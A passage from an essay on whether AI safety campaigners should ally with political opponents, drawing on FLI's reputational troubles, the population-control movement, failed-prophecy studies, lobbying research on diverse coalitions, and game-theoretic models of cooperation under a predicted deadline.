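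The reputational damage also spread to people who had no part in the decision. VICE opened its report by noting that FLI had received millions from Elon Musk. It asked Musk and another large donor, Vitalik Buterin, for comment, but neither replied. Tegmark objected that Musk had no say in FLI's grants.

FLI recovered quickly, at least in public. Its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development drew more than 33,000 signatures, according to the *FLI 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Officials still dealt with Tegmark, and the website of the Singapore government's AI conference has a profile of him, *Max Tegmark* (2025). Nobody knows how many people declined to sign or to invite him. FLI could also truthfully say that it had been careless and had withdrawn before anyone complained, a defence that a deliberate alliance would lack.

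Even so, critics were using the offer against FLI four years later. In September 2026 FLI organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke. Joseph Kishore attacked the meeting in the World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026). He cited the 2022 offer in a sentence that left out the withdrawal, and condemned Humans First, a right-wing partner, for its predecessor's part in the rally of January 6, 2021. The site opposes any such alliance and was never likely to support FLI, so its hostility did FLI little harm. But the new alliances make the old letter look worse, because critics can now cite what passed for a vetting failure in 2023 as evidence of a habit.

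### The population-control movement

The slowest reputational costs take decades to appear, and the movement to limit population growth is old enough to have suffered them. Its most famous advocate was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. In a 1967 article that grew into his book *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted vast famines "sometime between 1970 and 1985" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*), in which hundreds of millions of people would starve. Ehrlich also co-founded a campaign group, Zero Population Growth (ZPG). Keegan and Merchant explain in *The long shadow of Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb'* that he linked population to the environment and nuclear war, and so won left-wing support for a cause that had mostly belonged to the right.

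Ehrlich's warnings alarmed John Tanton, a small-town eye doctor from Michigan who took them "as prophecy", according to The Drift's *The War on Ecoterror*. *Nativists and Environmentalists* (2010), a timeline of the two movements, records that Tanton met Ehrlich at a congress in June 1970 and a year later became chairman of the national population committee of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. He held that post until 1975, then led ZPG until 1977. In 1979 he founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), which campaigns to reduce immigration, and later the Center for Immigration Studies and NumbersUSA. *How a network of conservationists and population control activists* (Normandin and Valles, 2015) traces the roots of today's campaign against immigration to this circle. Ehrlich served on FAIR's board of advisers until 2002.

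The Sierra Club's connection to Tanton harmed it more than twenty years after he left its committee. From the late 1990s into the early 2000s, activists tried to commit the club to immigration restriction, first through member ballots and then by electing their candidates to the board. Ehrlich and Tanton supported the effort, but the members defeated it. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Leader of Sierra Club Takeover Effort Resurfaces With New Anti-Immigrant Warning* (2009) reports that the leader of the attempt kept working with anti-immigration groups, including NumbersUSA, after leaving the board.

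The votes settled the club's policy, but restrictionists kept courting environmentalists. In *Greenwash* (2010), the Southern Poverty Law Center describes campaigns whose organisers mostly cared about something other than the environment. A group led by one of them, Roy Beck, had paid nearly half a million dollars to a news service that dismissed global warming as a "religion". The association hurt people on both sides. The Conversation's *A long fuse* says that as immigration came to supply more of America's population growth, white liberals who raised the subject risked accusations of racism. Restrictionists had to answer social conservatives who disliked population control. One such conservative argued in Human Life Review's *Hijacking Immigration?* that population controllers had captured the immigration issue.

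The history only partly supports the idea that people in a panic about famine accepted nativist allies and regretted it. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* (Merchant and Grace, 2024) shows that American scientists were already using soil erosion to argue for eugenics and immigration restriction in the 1920s. Guy Irving Burch, a eugenicist who wanted to keep immigrants out, brought the phrase "population explosion" into American debate in the 1930s. People like Burch already wanted such policies without a deadline to persuade them, and the alarm gave them a better argument.

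Ehrlich and Tanton are harder to classify. Ehrlich eventually disavowed eugenics and racism, yet he kept his seat at FAIR for years. Tanton seems to have joined the cause because he believed the forecasts. But according to The Drift, he came to believe that ethnicity mattered at least as much as numbers because of a novel, Jean Raspail's *The Camp of the Saints* (1973), in which mass immigration destroys European civilisation.

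ZPG's change of direction is the strongest evidence against blaming urgency for everything. By 1972 American women were having too few children to replace the population in the long run, and ZPG made immigration restriction its main policy even though the domestic danger was receding. Immigration was now the main source of growth left to oppose, so ZPG's goal of ending population growth gave it a reason to take up the issue. A campaign to limit AI training has no similar reason to do so.

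The urgency of the alarm did harm by giving restrictionists a respectable audience and putting Tanton in posts where he could meet supporters. Most of the blame came later, for organisations Tanton built after leaving ZPG, and it continues. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, Keegan and Merchant linked his ideas to the Trump administration's case for mass deportation.

ZPG eventually renamed itself Population Connection. Starkey (2017) reports in *Whatever Happened to "ZPG?"* that the group changed its name because a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo had turned opinion against population targets and towards women's health and rights. Some members still prefer the old name because they find it more urgent.

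### When the predicted date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of failed predictions, suggests that a movement can survive one easily. The book, by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers shortly before it. According to the book, when neither came, the group believed more firmly than ever and began to seek converts, which it had previously avoided.

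Festinger's papers contradict the book. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) examined newly unsealed files and found that the group had sought converts for months before the date. Martin soon told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and her group dissolved. The researchers had also helped cause what they reported. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Only then did she write the message that the group's goodness had called off the flood. Some followers held on to that message for a few days, but Kelly found no sign that their belief lasted.

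Other groups have mostly done badly too. The religion scholar Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that a failed prophecy seldom destroys a group and tends to strengthen it. Kelly checked five of Melton's examples of survival and found that two of the groups had fallen apart immediately and a third had lost many members. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) concludes that groups most often end after a prophecy fails, and that earlier scholars missed this partly because surviving groups are easier to find. Groups do better when their prediction rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it rests on a leader's private revelations. AI forecasters who publish their data and methods may have some of this protection, but a research group with a wrong model is very different from a flying-saucer cult, so the comparison is weak evidence.

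Ehrlich, who had the authority of science, kept his audience even though the famines he predicted did not come. In 2009 he explained that he had not foreseen the Green Revolution, a huge rise in farm output, but he still called the book a success. Some of his readers suffered more than he did. In a letter reproduced in Econlib's *A Sad, Sad Ehrlich Story*, a man who read the book at college and took it to heart calls himself "gullible and stupid" and says he now has no grandchildren.

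A movement that fears a near catastrophe will probably suffer some embarrassment even if its forecasts are perfect. If a group correctly puts the chance of catastrophe within five years at 30%, there is a 70% chance that the five years will pass without one, and few critics will remember that the group's forecast allowed for this. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, observes that the leading thinkers of such movements are usually careful about dates while their followers are not. In August 2025 Tegmark said that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over" (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). The word "could" makes this claim almost impossible to refute, but critics will probably still mock him for it in August 2027.

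AI safety researchers have already suffered some of this reputational damage. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts. The date in the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, was still more than a year away. The officials' judgment looks worse now, since AI then progressed faster than most forecasters expected. But officials were making policy based on it at the time, so the researchers lost influence even though their prediction had not failed.

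In a discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a reader inside the movement agreed that effective altruists overestimate how near AGI is and "will incur some credibility costs", but thought the work worthwhile because even a 10% chance of AGI from current methods would justify it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, fears in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people will have stopped listening by the time true AGI arrives. If he is right, a false alarm threatens lives as well as reputations, because it makes a later danger harder to prevent.

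A group can avoid much of this by not justifying an alliance with a predicted date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, thinks AGI would deserve a great deal of work if it were possible at any time in the next thirty years. If a group accepts an ally for that reason, the alliance does not become embarrassing just because no catastrophe has happened by 2028.

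### The cost of caution

A movement can also protect its reputation and still achieve nothing. In the earlier example of the licensing bill, the nationalists' separate campaign raised the bill's chances from 20% to 35%. If a safety group persuaded them to stay silent to protect its own image, the bill would lose those 15 percentage points, and donors would never see the loss. Rejected alliances don't make the news as embarrassing ones do, so a group that learns only from scandals will become too careful.

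Landau-Taylor's history of AI safety suggests that a movement can win respect and still fail. The movement won endorsements from Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton, billions of dollars from donors and senior posts in Washington. Yet in his account it sped up the technology it feared. DeepMind's first investor met the company's founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and a conference organised by FLI helped to inspire OpenAI. Landau-Taylor doubts that superintelligence is near and opposes most of what the movement wants. He also faults it for using its influence badly, not for being too timid to use it. Still, if his account is even partly right, the movement's good reputation did little to slow AI down.

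Worry about reputation can also damage trust between colleagues, and it may lead a group to disown a partner before it knows what the partner did. The communications head who condemned FLI within six hours later said he had wanted to show, especially to other non-white members, that effective altruism was not racist. Another participant accepted his apology but still thought the motive was political, and wanted the movement to aim at giving people accurate beliefs "even when that makes EA look bad".

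The population debate offers a more serious example. Kovarik (2026) recalls in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that Ehrlich believed scientists had a responsibility to speak out. He did so, and he was wrong. Many demographers knew that his argument was weak. Ansley Coale criticised its reasoning before the Population Association of America in 1968, and Frank Notestein did so in 1970. But according to Merchant and Grace, demographers rarely took their objections to the public, because the alarm about population won support for their own programmes to reduce birth rates. ZPG had therefore lost the respect of many experts by 1970 with little public sign of it. The demographers kept their popular support, and the public went on hearing mainly from Ehrlich. Between 1975 and 1977 India's government sterilised an estimated eight million people, paying some and forcing others. Nobody can know whether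 open criticism from demographers would have restrained the campaign.

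## Whether politically mixed coalitions win more

The licensing bill example assumed that the nationalists' campaign improved the bill's chances. Real campaigners have to find out whether an unlikely ally would improve theirs. If it would not, Δ is zero or negative and the alliance fails the acceptance condition, however near the catastrophe is. Political scientists have studied mixed coalitions mostly in lobbying fights over much smaller matters. They have found fairly good evidence that it helps a coalition to include different kinds of organisation, but much weaker evidence that it helps to include different politics.

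### How an unlikely ally might help

The simplest advantage of a politically mixed coalition is that it can get a hearing with more legislators. A legislator from a farming district has little reason to meet a group of AI researchers from California, but will probably take a call from churches and employers back home.

Allies who usually disagree also give legislators information. Every lobby describes its own bill as wise and popular, so a legislator learns little from hearing it again. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and a set of like-minded groups endorses 90% of the good bills it considers and 60% of the bad ones. Its endorsement raises the probability that the bill is good from 50% to only 60%. Suppose also that two groups that usually fight each other jointly endorse just 30% of the good bills and 5% of the bad ones, because each annoys its own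 members by siding with the other. Their joint endorsement raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

Agreement is credible because the partners sacrifice something to reach it. This is awkward for anyone who takes the slogan about working with anyone literally. If a safety group announces that it will stand beside any partner, a legislator learns almost nothing from seeing it beside a particular one.

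A mixed coalition may also prevent partisan coding, in which people come to see a policy as belonging to one political side. It is harder for a Republican to attack an AI bill as a left-wing project if prominent Republicans support it.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave such alliances their best-known name, "bootleggers and Baptists", in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups never had to meet. But a ban suits bootleggers only if plenty of people keep drinking. An ally with a different motive may push for a version of the law that does little to achieve its original purpose.

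Opponents of AI regulation already make a bootlegger accusation. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry say that AI safety groups promote rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Allies such as the teachers' union and Steve Bannon help answer the accusation because neither has an obvious stake in Anthropic's sales.

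### What the lobbying studies found

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines how groups representing poor Americans lobbied in the years before the 1996 welfare reform. They had little money, and made up for it by working with very different partners, whom they chose issue by issue. These coalitions pooled different kinds of resources and gave legislators information. One proposal, the "family cap", would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Opponents of abortion feared that it would encourage abortions, so they opposed it alongside liberal advocates for the poor. The Senate removed the cap from its bill in September 1995. The overhaul still became law the following year, although liberal groups had urged a veto. Phinney's study is qualitative, so it is better evidence of how such coalitions work than of how often they win.

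In *Prioritized Interests* (2017), Geoffrey Lorenz defined "interest diversity" as the variety of identities, causes and industries that a set of organisations represents. He then subtracted the diversity of a bill's opponents from that of its supporters. In a 2020 article, he applied this measure to more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die because a committee never takes them up, so he looked at which ones committees did take up.

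In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz reports that committees favoured bills with diverse supporters, and calls the difference substantial. Other things being equal, larger coalitions did worse than smaller ones. He found no association between campaign contributions and committees' choices. Lorenz thinks committee chairs want to spend their limited time on bills that can pass, and treat diverse support as a sign that a bill can. This would explain why the preference for diverse support was stronger when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, or the two chambers of Congress, since a bill then needs support from both parties.

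Wiebke Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, found that diversity can also hurt. She studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that policymakers value broad support more when many people are watching, because they worry about a backlash, and that coalition partners have a stronger reason to overcome their differences when they face heavy competition. When there is little lobbying, cooperating is still difficult but brings less benefit.

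AI legislation now gets a lot of attention in Washington, so Junk's result supports using mixed coalitions for the big bills. It counts against them for measures such as an obscure amendment to an agency's budget, where a safety group may do better alone or with partners it already knows. An urgent deadline doesn't change this, and may strengthen the case for small amendments that can pass quickly.

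### Different interests or different politics

A coalition of dentists, truck drivers and librarians is diverse by Lorenz's measure even if they all vote the same way. Junk likewise studied mixtures such as business associations with charities. Neither result directly shows that a left-wing group gains by joining a right-wing one.

Maraam Dwidar tested organisational diversity and bipartisanship separately in Dwidar (2021), *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she gave Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as an example of the first, and the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association (NRA) as an example of the second. American federal agencies have to publish a draft of a rule and read the public's comments before they settle it. For nearly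 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015, Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the wording in each coalition's comments appeared in the final rule. Organisational diversity was associated with considerably more influence, but bipartisanship was not. She suggests that different kinds of organisation contribute different knowledge, and can agree on a proposal without partisan divisions.

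But agency officials don't face voters, so they may care less than legislators about political cover. Alexander Love studied legislators in a 2021 master's thesis, *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals*. He took groups' public positions on more than 6,000 bills introduced in Congress between 2007 and 2017, placed the groups on a left–right scale, and looked at whether members of Congress cosponsored bills after groups had declared their support. As the supporting coalition became more ideologically spread out, Democrats became less likely to cosponsor the bill and Republicans more likely.

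Love thinks Democrats hear from more single-issue groups, which contradict one another more often, so Democrats find it harder to know which unfamiliar supporters to trust. He also raises the possibility that Democrats simply prefer bills backed by narrow coalitions. Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort and has no legal effect. Still, the result should worry a safety group whose existing allies are mostly Democrats. If it added a right-wing partner, it could gain some Republican cosponsors and lose Democratic ones, and the alliance would look like a success if the group counted only the Republicans it gained.

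The most encouraging evidence for politically mixed coalitions comes from a book in progress by Jesse Crosson, Xander Furnas and Lorenz, which Crosson described to Grossmann (2025) in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*. Since the 1990s, American interest groups have increasingly sorted themselves into two teams, and they prove their loyalty by taking positions outside their speciality. A list of supporters from many fields may therefore contain only one party's usual allies. Crosson says that a coalition that does cross party lines is as effective as ever and "maybe even more effective", because legislators know how hard it was to build. He gave no figures for this.

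The same sorting makes these coalitions rare. Crosson has heard of party leaders threatening to neglect a group's main issue unless it stops helping the other side, although he says this is hard to test at scale. Some groups respond by hiding their cooperation. He mentions the NRA working with Defenders of Wildlife to preserve land in the West, and doubts that the NRA would want its members to know. A hidden alliance can still give groups access to legislators, but legislators who don't know about it can't take it as a sign of broad support.

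Allies on one bill can still be opponents at the next election. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) reports Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez's finding that interest groups form something like two party coalitions in elections but not in legislative debates. Groups often want the same law for different reasons. This is better evidence for loose alliances, such as a joint statement on one bill, than for a shared organisation.

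### Winning coalitions and easy bills

None of these researchers could assign allies to bills at random, and groups choose carefully which bills to support. A bill that nearly everyone likes will attract diverse supporters and tend to pass whether or not they do anything.

If diverse coalitions tend to form behind bills that are already popular, they could win much more often without having any effect. Suppose there are 1,000 popular bills, of which 40% pass, and 1,000 divisive ones, of which 5% pass, whatever coalitions support them. Diverse coalitions form behind 600 of the popular bills and 100 of the divisive ones. Of the 700 bills with diverse support, 245 pass, or 35%. Of the other 1,300, 205 pass, or 16%. A researcher who could not tell popular bills from divisive ones would conclude that a diverse coalition more than doubles a bill's chances.

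The bias can also run the other way if groups look for unusual partners mainly when they face strong opposition. The win rate of diverse coalitions will then understate how much diversity helps. Researchers can adjust for a bill's topic or the power of its sponsor, but not for everything a lobbyist knows about its prospects. The records of groups' positions in Congress that Lorenz and Love used are also incomplete, and overrepresent bills that made progress or had many cosponsors.

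These comparisons exclude coalitions that collapsed before taking a position. A safety group deciding whether to approach the nationalists has to consider that outcome too, because it may lose friends just by trying.

A coalition's measured success also depends on what it asked for. Partners who disagree about most things may settle on a modest request, and modest requests are easier to win. Researchers who compare the resulting policy with what the coalition wanted would count this as a success, even though the policy may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

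### Endorsements and opinion polls

Experiments on public opinion can avoid the selection problem, because the researcher decides who hears which endorsement. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous welfare programme or a harsh one and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals backed the harsh programme if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservatives backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson found that an endorsement from a leader of the other party could turn people against a policy, while one from a leader of their own party did little to win them over.

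An unexpected messenger can be more persuasive. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A denial by a Republican politician, who had a political interest in letting the rumour spread, worked best.

These experiments don't test mixed coalitions on AI, and their results conflict. Bannon's signature on an AI declaration may impress a Republican who expects such declarations to come from the left, but it may also make a Democrat distrust the whole document. Adding an equally well-known Democrat might offset that distrust, or each side might notice only the name it hates. A campaign could find out fairly cheaply by showing voters the same proposal with different lists of supporters. It should do this before publishing the list, since it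 can't easily remove a name afterwards.

Republicans and Democrats have unusually similar opinions on AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Polling on the principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found support of 69% to 80%. These figures suggest that a mixed coalition could recruit many people. They are much weaker evidence that voters would stay with it once their own party's leaders attacked a particular bill. Broad principles also tend to attract more agreement than the laws that put them into effect, which have drawbacks and opponents.

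People can worry about AI without worrying about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. These allies can still agree with the movement on a law, but they may want a different one.

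### Keeping AI from becoming one party's issue

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, compares AI safety campaigners to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will wonder how serious the asteroid can be. The essay accepts that campaigners have to engage in politics to get limits on computing power, licences or treaties. It asks them to give up all other politics, which it calls "hobby politics". Safety organisations would endorse no candidates, except perhaps on AI safety grounds, and take no positions on other subjects. The more public a person's role, the more they would keep their other causes to themselves. The movement would also cultivate champions on both left and right.

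The essay cites climate change as a warning, because the issue became partisan even though campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet. According to the essay, threatened industries spent heavily to make climate policy look left-wing, and the proposed solutions resembled things the left already wanted. Activists then took up one unrelated cause after another, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a wider political package. One commenter thought this history too simple, pointing out that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly over climate action.

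Formal nonpartisanship would probably help, but it limits only what a safety group itself says. Bannon and Bernie Sanders both speak to large audiences about many other issues, and a group that never mentions immigration can still become associated with an ally who often does. The proposal therefore works best when alliances are loose and the allies on both sides are similarly prominent. It works poorly for a shared organisation, or for a coalition whose only famous member belongs to one party.

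Another commenter wanted the movement to join the left. If safety-minded people had been less "allergic to the left", the commenter argued, they would have distrusted the profit motive and been slower to take jobs at AI companies. Someone replied that Republicans will hold power until at least 2028, and that several of them, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, are already worried about AI. If the danger arrives before then, an alliance with only the left would probably gain power too late.

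Others in the movement think campaigners have little control over whether AI becomes a partisan issue, because in a two-party system any issue that becomes prominent enough will divide the parties. They would rather keep AI out of the headlines for as long as possible and pass useful bills through "Secret Congress", a nickname for the bipartisan lawmaking that voters seldom notice. The policy commentator Anton Leicht also opposes building a popular movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that the demands that draw a crowd, such as a halt to data-centre construction, don't necessarily make good policy. He fears that a movement trying to satisfy everyone would drop extinction risk from its agenda and could also damage the experts' credibility.

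Junk's results are a problem for people who want both quiet legislation and a famous coalition, because diverse coalitions did worse on the quiet issues. A group that hopes to pass a bill unnoticed also has little use for an ally whose main asset is an enormous audience.

Advocates of a mass movement think it is too late for quiet methods. Alex McCoy, who leads left-wing coalition work at Humans First, tells Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He says Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and whoever takes part will shape the result. On this view, the movement should campaign on jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and raise the risk of extinction once people are listening.

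Some experimental evidence supports starting with harms other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also contrasts the 300 or so people at the largest protest held by PauseAI, a campaign group, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. That comparison is weaker, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, and stopping one data centre falls far short of stopping superintelligence.

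Crosson's account of interest groups gives the strongest reason to act early, whichever approach is right. Once an issue becomes tied to a party's brand, groups working on it come under pressure to show loyalty to that party on every other issue, and working across party lines gets harder. For example, he says many members of environmental groups would gladly work with hunters and anglers on the right, but find it harder than they once did. The same may already be happening with AI. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it.

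### How an alliance could increase the danger

The ways an alliance can backfire are easier to see if Δ is split into parts. Let q₀ be the chance that a safety bill passes without the ally, and r₀ the amount by which that bill would lower the probability of catastrophe. Let q₁ and r₁ be the same quantities with the ally. Let b be any danger that the alliance adds elsewhere, for example by making the next bill harder to pass. Then

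Δ = q₁r₁ − q₀r₀ − b.

In the licensing example, q₀ is 20%, q₁ is 35%, and r₀ and r₁ are both one percentage point. If b is zero, Δ is 0.15 percentage points.

Now suppose the ally insists on changes that leave the bill only 70% as protective. The gain shrinks to 0.045 points, so a backlash worth 0.05 points would make Δ negative. If the changes weaken the bill by more than 43%, Δ is negative even without a backlash. The bill would still be more likely to pass, so the campaign could win and still leave everyone in more danger than if it had worked alone.

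An ally can also reduce q₁ directly by driving away more votes than it brings. Love's findings about Democrats suggest how this might happen. The votes of undecided legislators matter most, and a safety group can ask some of them how the ally would affect their vote before it signs anything.

Leicht thinks the existing coalition has already done a less obvious kind of harm. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how safety groups joined a broad alliance to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws. The alliance ranged from labour unions to right-wing populists and was good at blocking proposals. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, then published a draft bill that would have turned the most ambitious state safety rules into federal law in return for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against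 Trahan that hardly mentioned safety. Leicht argues that most of their allies would never have accepted such a trade.

He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, so the immediate loss may have been small. He worries more that other politicians will now avoid proposing compromises, which would count towards b. Leicht says the groups that opposed the draft believe time is on their side, because public concern is growing and a later deal will be better. That may be good political judgment, but waiting is a strange strategy for anyone who joined the alliance because they thought only five years were left.

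## Whether such allies can trust each other

The formula for Δ uses q₁, the chance that a bill passes with the ally's help, which assumes that the ally keeps helping until the vote. An ally who leaves halfway can take votes and private knowledge of the campaign to the other side. Partners in an instrumental alliance lack the shared beliefs that hold friends together. They have little to keep them together except the expectation that they will need each other again, which is hard to sustain if one of them thinks everyone will soon be dead.

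### The chance of another round

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), gives each player $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. For two campaign groups, defecting might mean making a private deal with an AI company, or attacking the partner to please one's own donors.

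In a single round, defecting always pays better. It earns $5 instead of $3 against a player who cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing against one who defects. But if both players reason this way and defect, they get $1 each, when cooperating would have earned them $3 each.

The answer can change if they expect to meet again. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

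3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of another round is at least 50%. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people in laboratory experiments cooperate more as the chance of another round rises.

Suppose two groups deal with each other once a year, and both believe there is a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years. If the risk is the same every year, their chance of surviving each year, w, is the fifth root of 0.1, or about 63%. That is above the 50% threshold, so even very frightened people can have good reason to keep their promises. w would fall below the threshold only if the chance of catastrophe within five years exceeded about 97%.

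But a 63% chance of another round is only a little above the minimum that makes cooperation worthwhile. Partnerships also end because a director resigns or a donor loses interest. If events like these end one partnership in four each year, the chance of another round falls to 47%, which is below that minimum.

The calculation also assumes that a betrayed partner never forgives. Many people would behave more like "tit for tat", the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournaments, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit for tat, a player can defect one year and make amends the next, earning $5 and $0 in alternate years. This earns more than steady cooperation if w is below two-thirds, and 63% is just below that. A partner who expects to die soon can therefore gain by exploiting a forgiving group.

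Such a partner is also cheaper to bribe. At w = 63%, a one-time offer of more than about $6.40 makes it worthwhile to betray an unforgiving partner, because that partner's future cooperation is worth so little. At w = 90%, the offer would have to exceed $21.

More frequent dealings help. If the two groups meet every month, the same 90% danger leaves a 96% chance of surviving until the next meeting. But each group also has to find out quickly whether the other has defected. Axelrod thinks arms control agreements, for example, are stable only if each side can detect violations soon enough. If the two groups meet monthly but see each other's accounts only once a year, their dealings over money are still effectively yearly.

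Partners can cooperate without liking each other. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The same small units faced each other for long periods, which made retaliation likely. Axelrod concludes that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship will last. A soldier who expected to die within the year could still expect the two units to go on facing each other, but extinction would remove the units too.

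### A known last round

A constant yearly risk damages cooperation much less than a known final date. If two players know they will meet exactly five more times, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the fifth round. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the fourth, because cooperating then would bring no reward in the fifth. By the same reasoning, called backward induction, they defect in every earlier round too.

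The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the same argument works if both players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, and each knows that the other knows it. "We will all be dead within five years" sets such a limit, whereas "We have a 37% chance of dying each year" may express much the same fear without setting one.

People seldom follow this logic fully. According to the Encyclopedia, people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) describes a similar pattern in experiments, where players cooperate more at the start of longer games and less as the end approaches.

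Allies also rarely agree on the date of the predicted catastrophe. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. AI forecasters disagree by far more than that, so two partners who argue about timelines may be safer with each other than two who agree on the year. Political deadlines are a more practical worry, because everyone knows the date of a vote or an election.

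Uncertainty about the other player can have a similar effect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that one player sees a small chance that the other automatically plays tit for tat. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal that they weren't playing it and end the other's cooperation. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in nearly every round. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model on real players and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

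Five years may be too short for the proof to give such allies much reassurance. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 10% chance that the other player is committed to tit for tat, it rules out early defection only while more than about 60 rounds remain, and then only in the more favourable equilibria. Five years of monthly meetings is 60 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose, so cooperation could last much longer than they proved.

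### How the ally sees it

Cooperation in that model depends on doubt about whether a player is purely self-interested. If both players come to know for certain that one of them is, and each knows that the other knows, both defect from then on. A campaigner who says that later consequences don't matter because we will all be dead undermines an alliance in a similar way. The penalty for breaking a promise nearly always comes later, so the campaigner has announced a reason to break promises.

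Distrust can ruin an alliance even if the ally has no fear of extinction. A nationalist organisation might put the chance of the two groups still working together in a year at 95% and be willing to cooperate. But if it thinks the safety group puts the chance at 40%, it will expect betrayal and try to protect itself, most simply by asking for its reward first.

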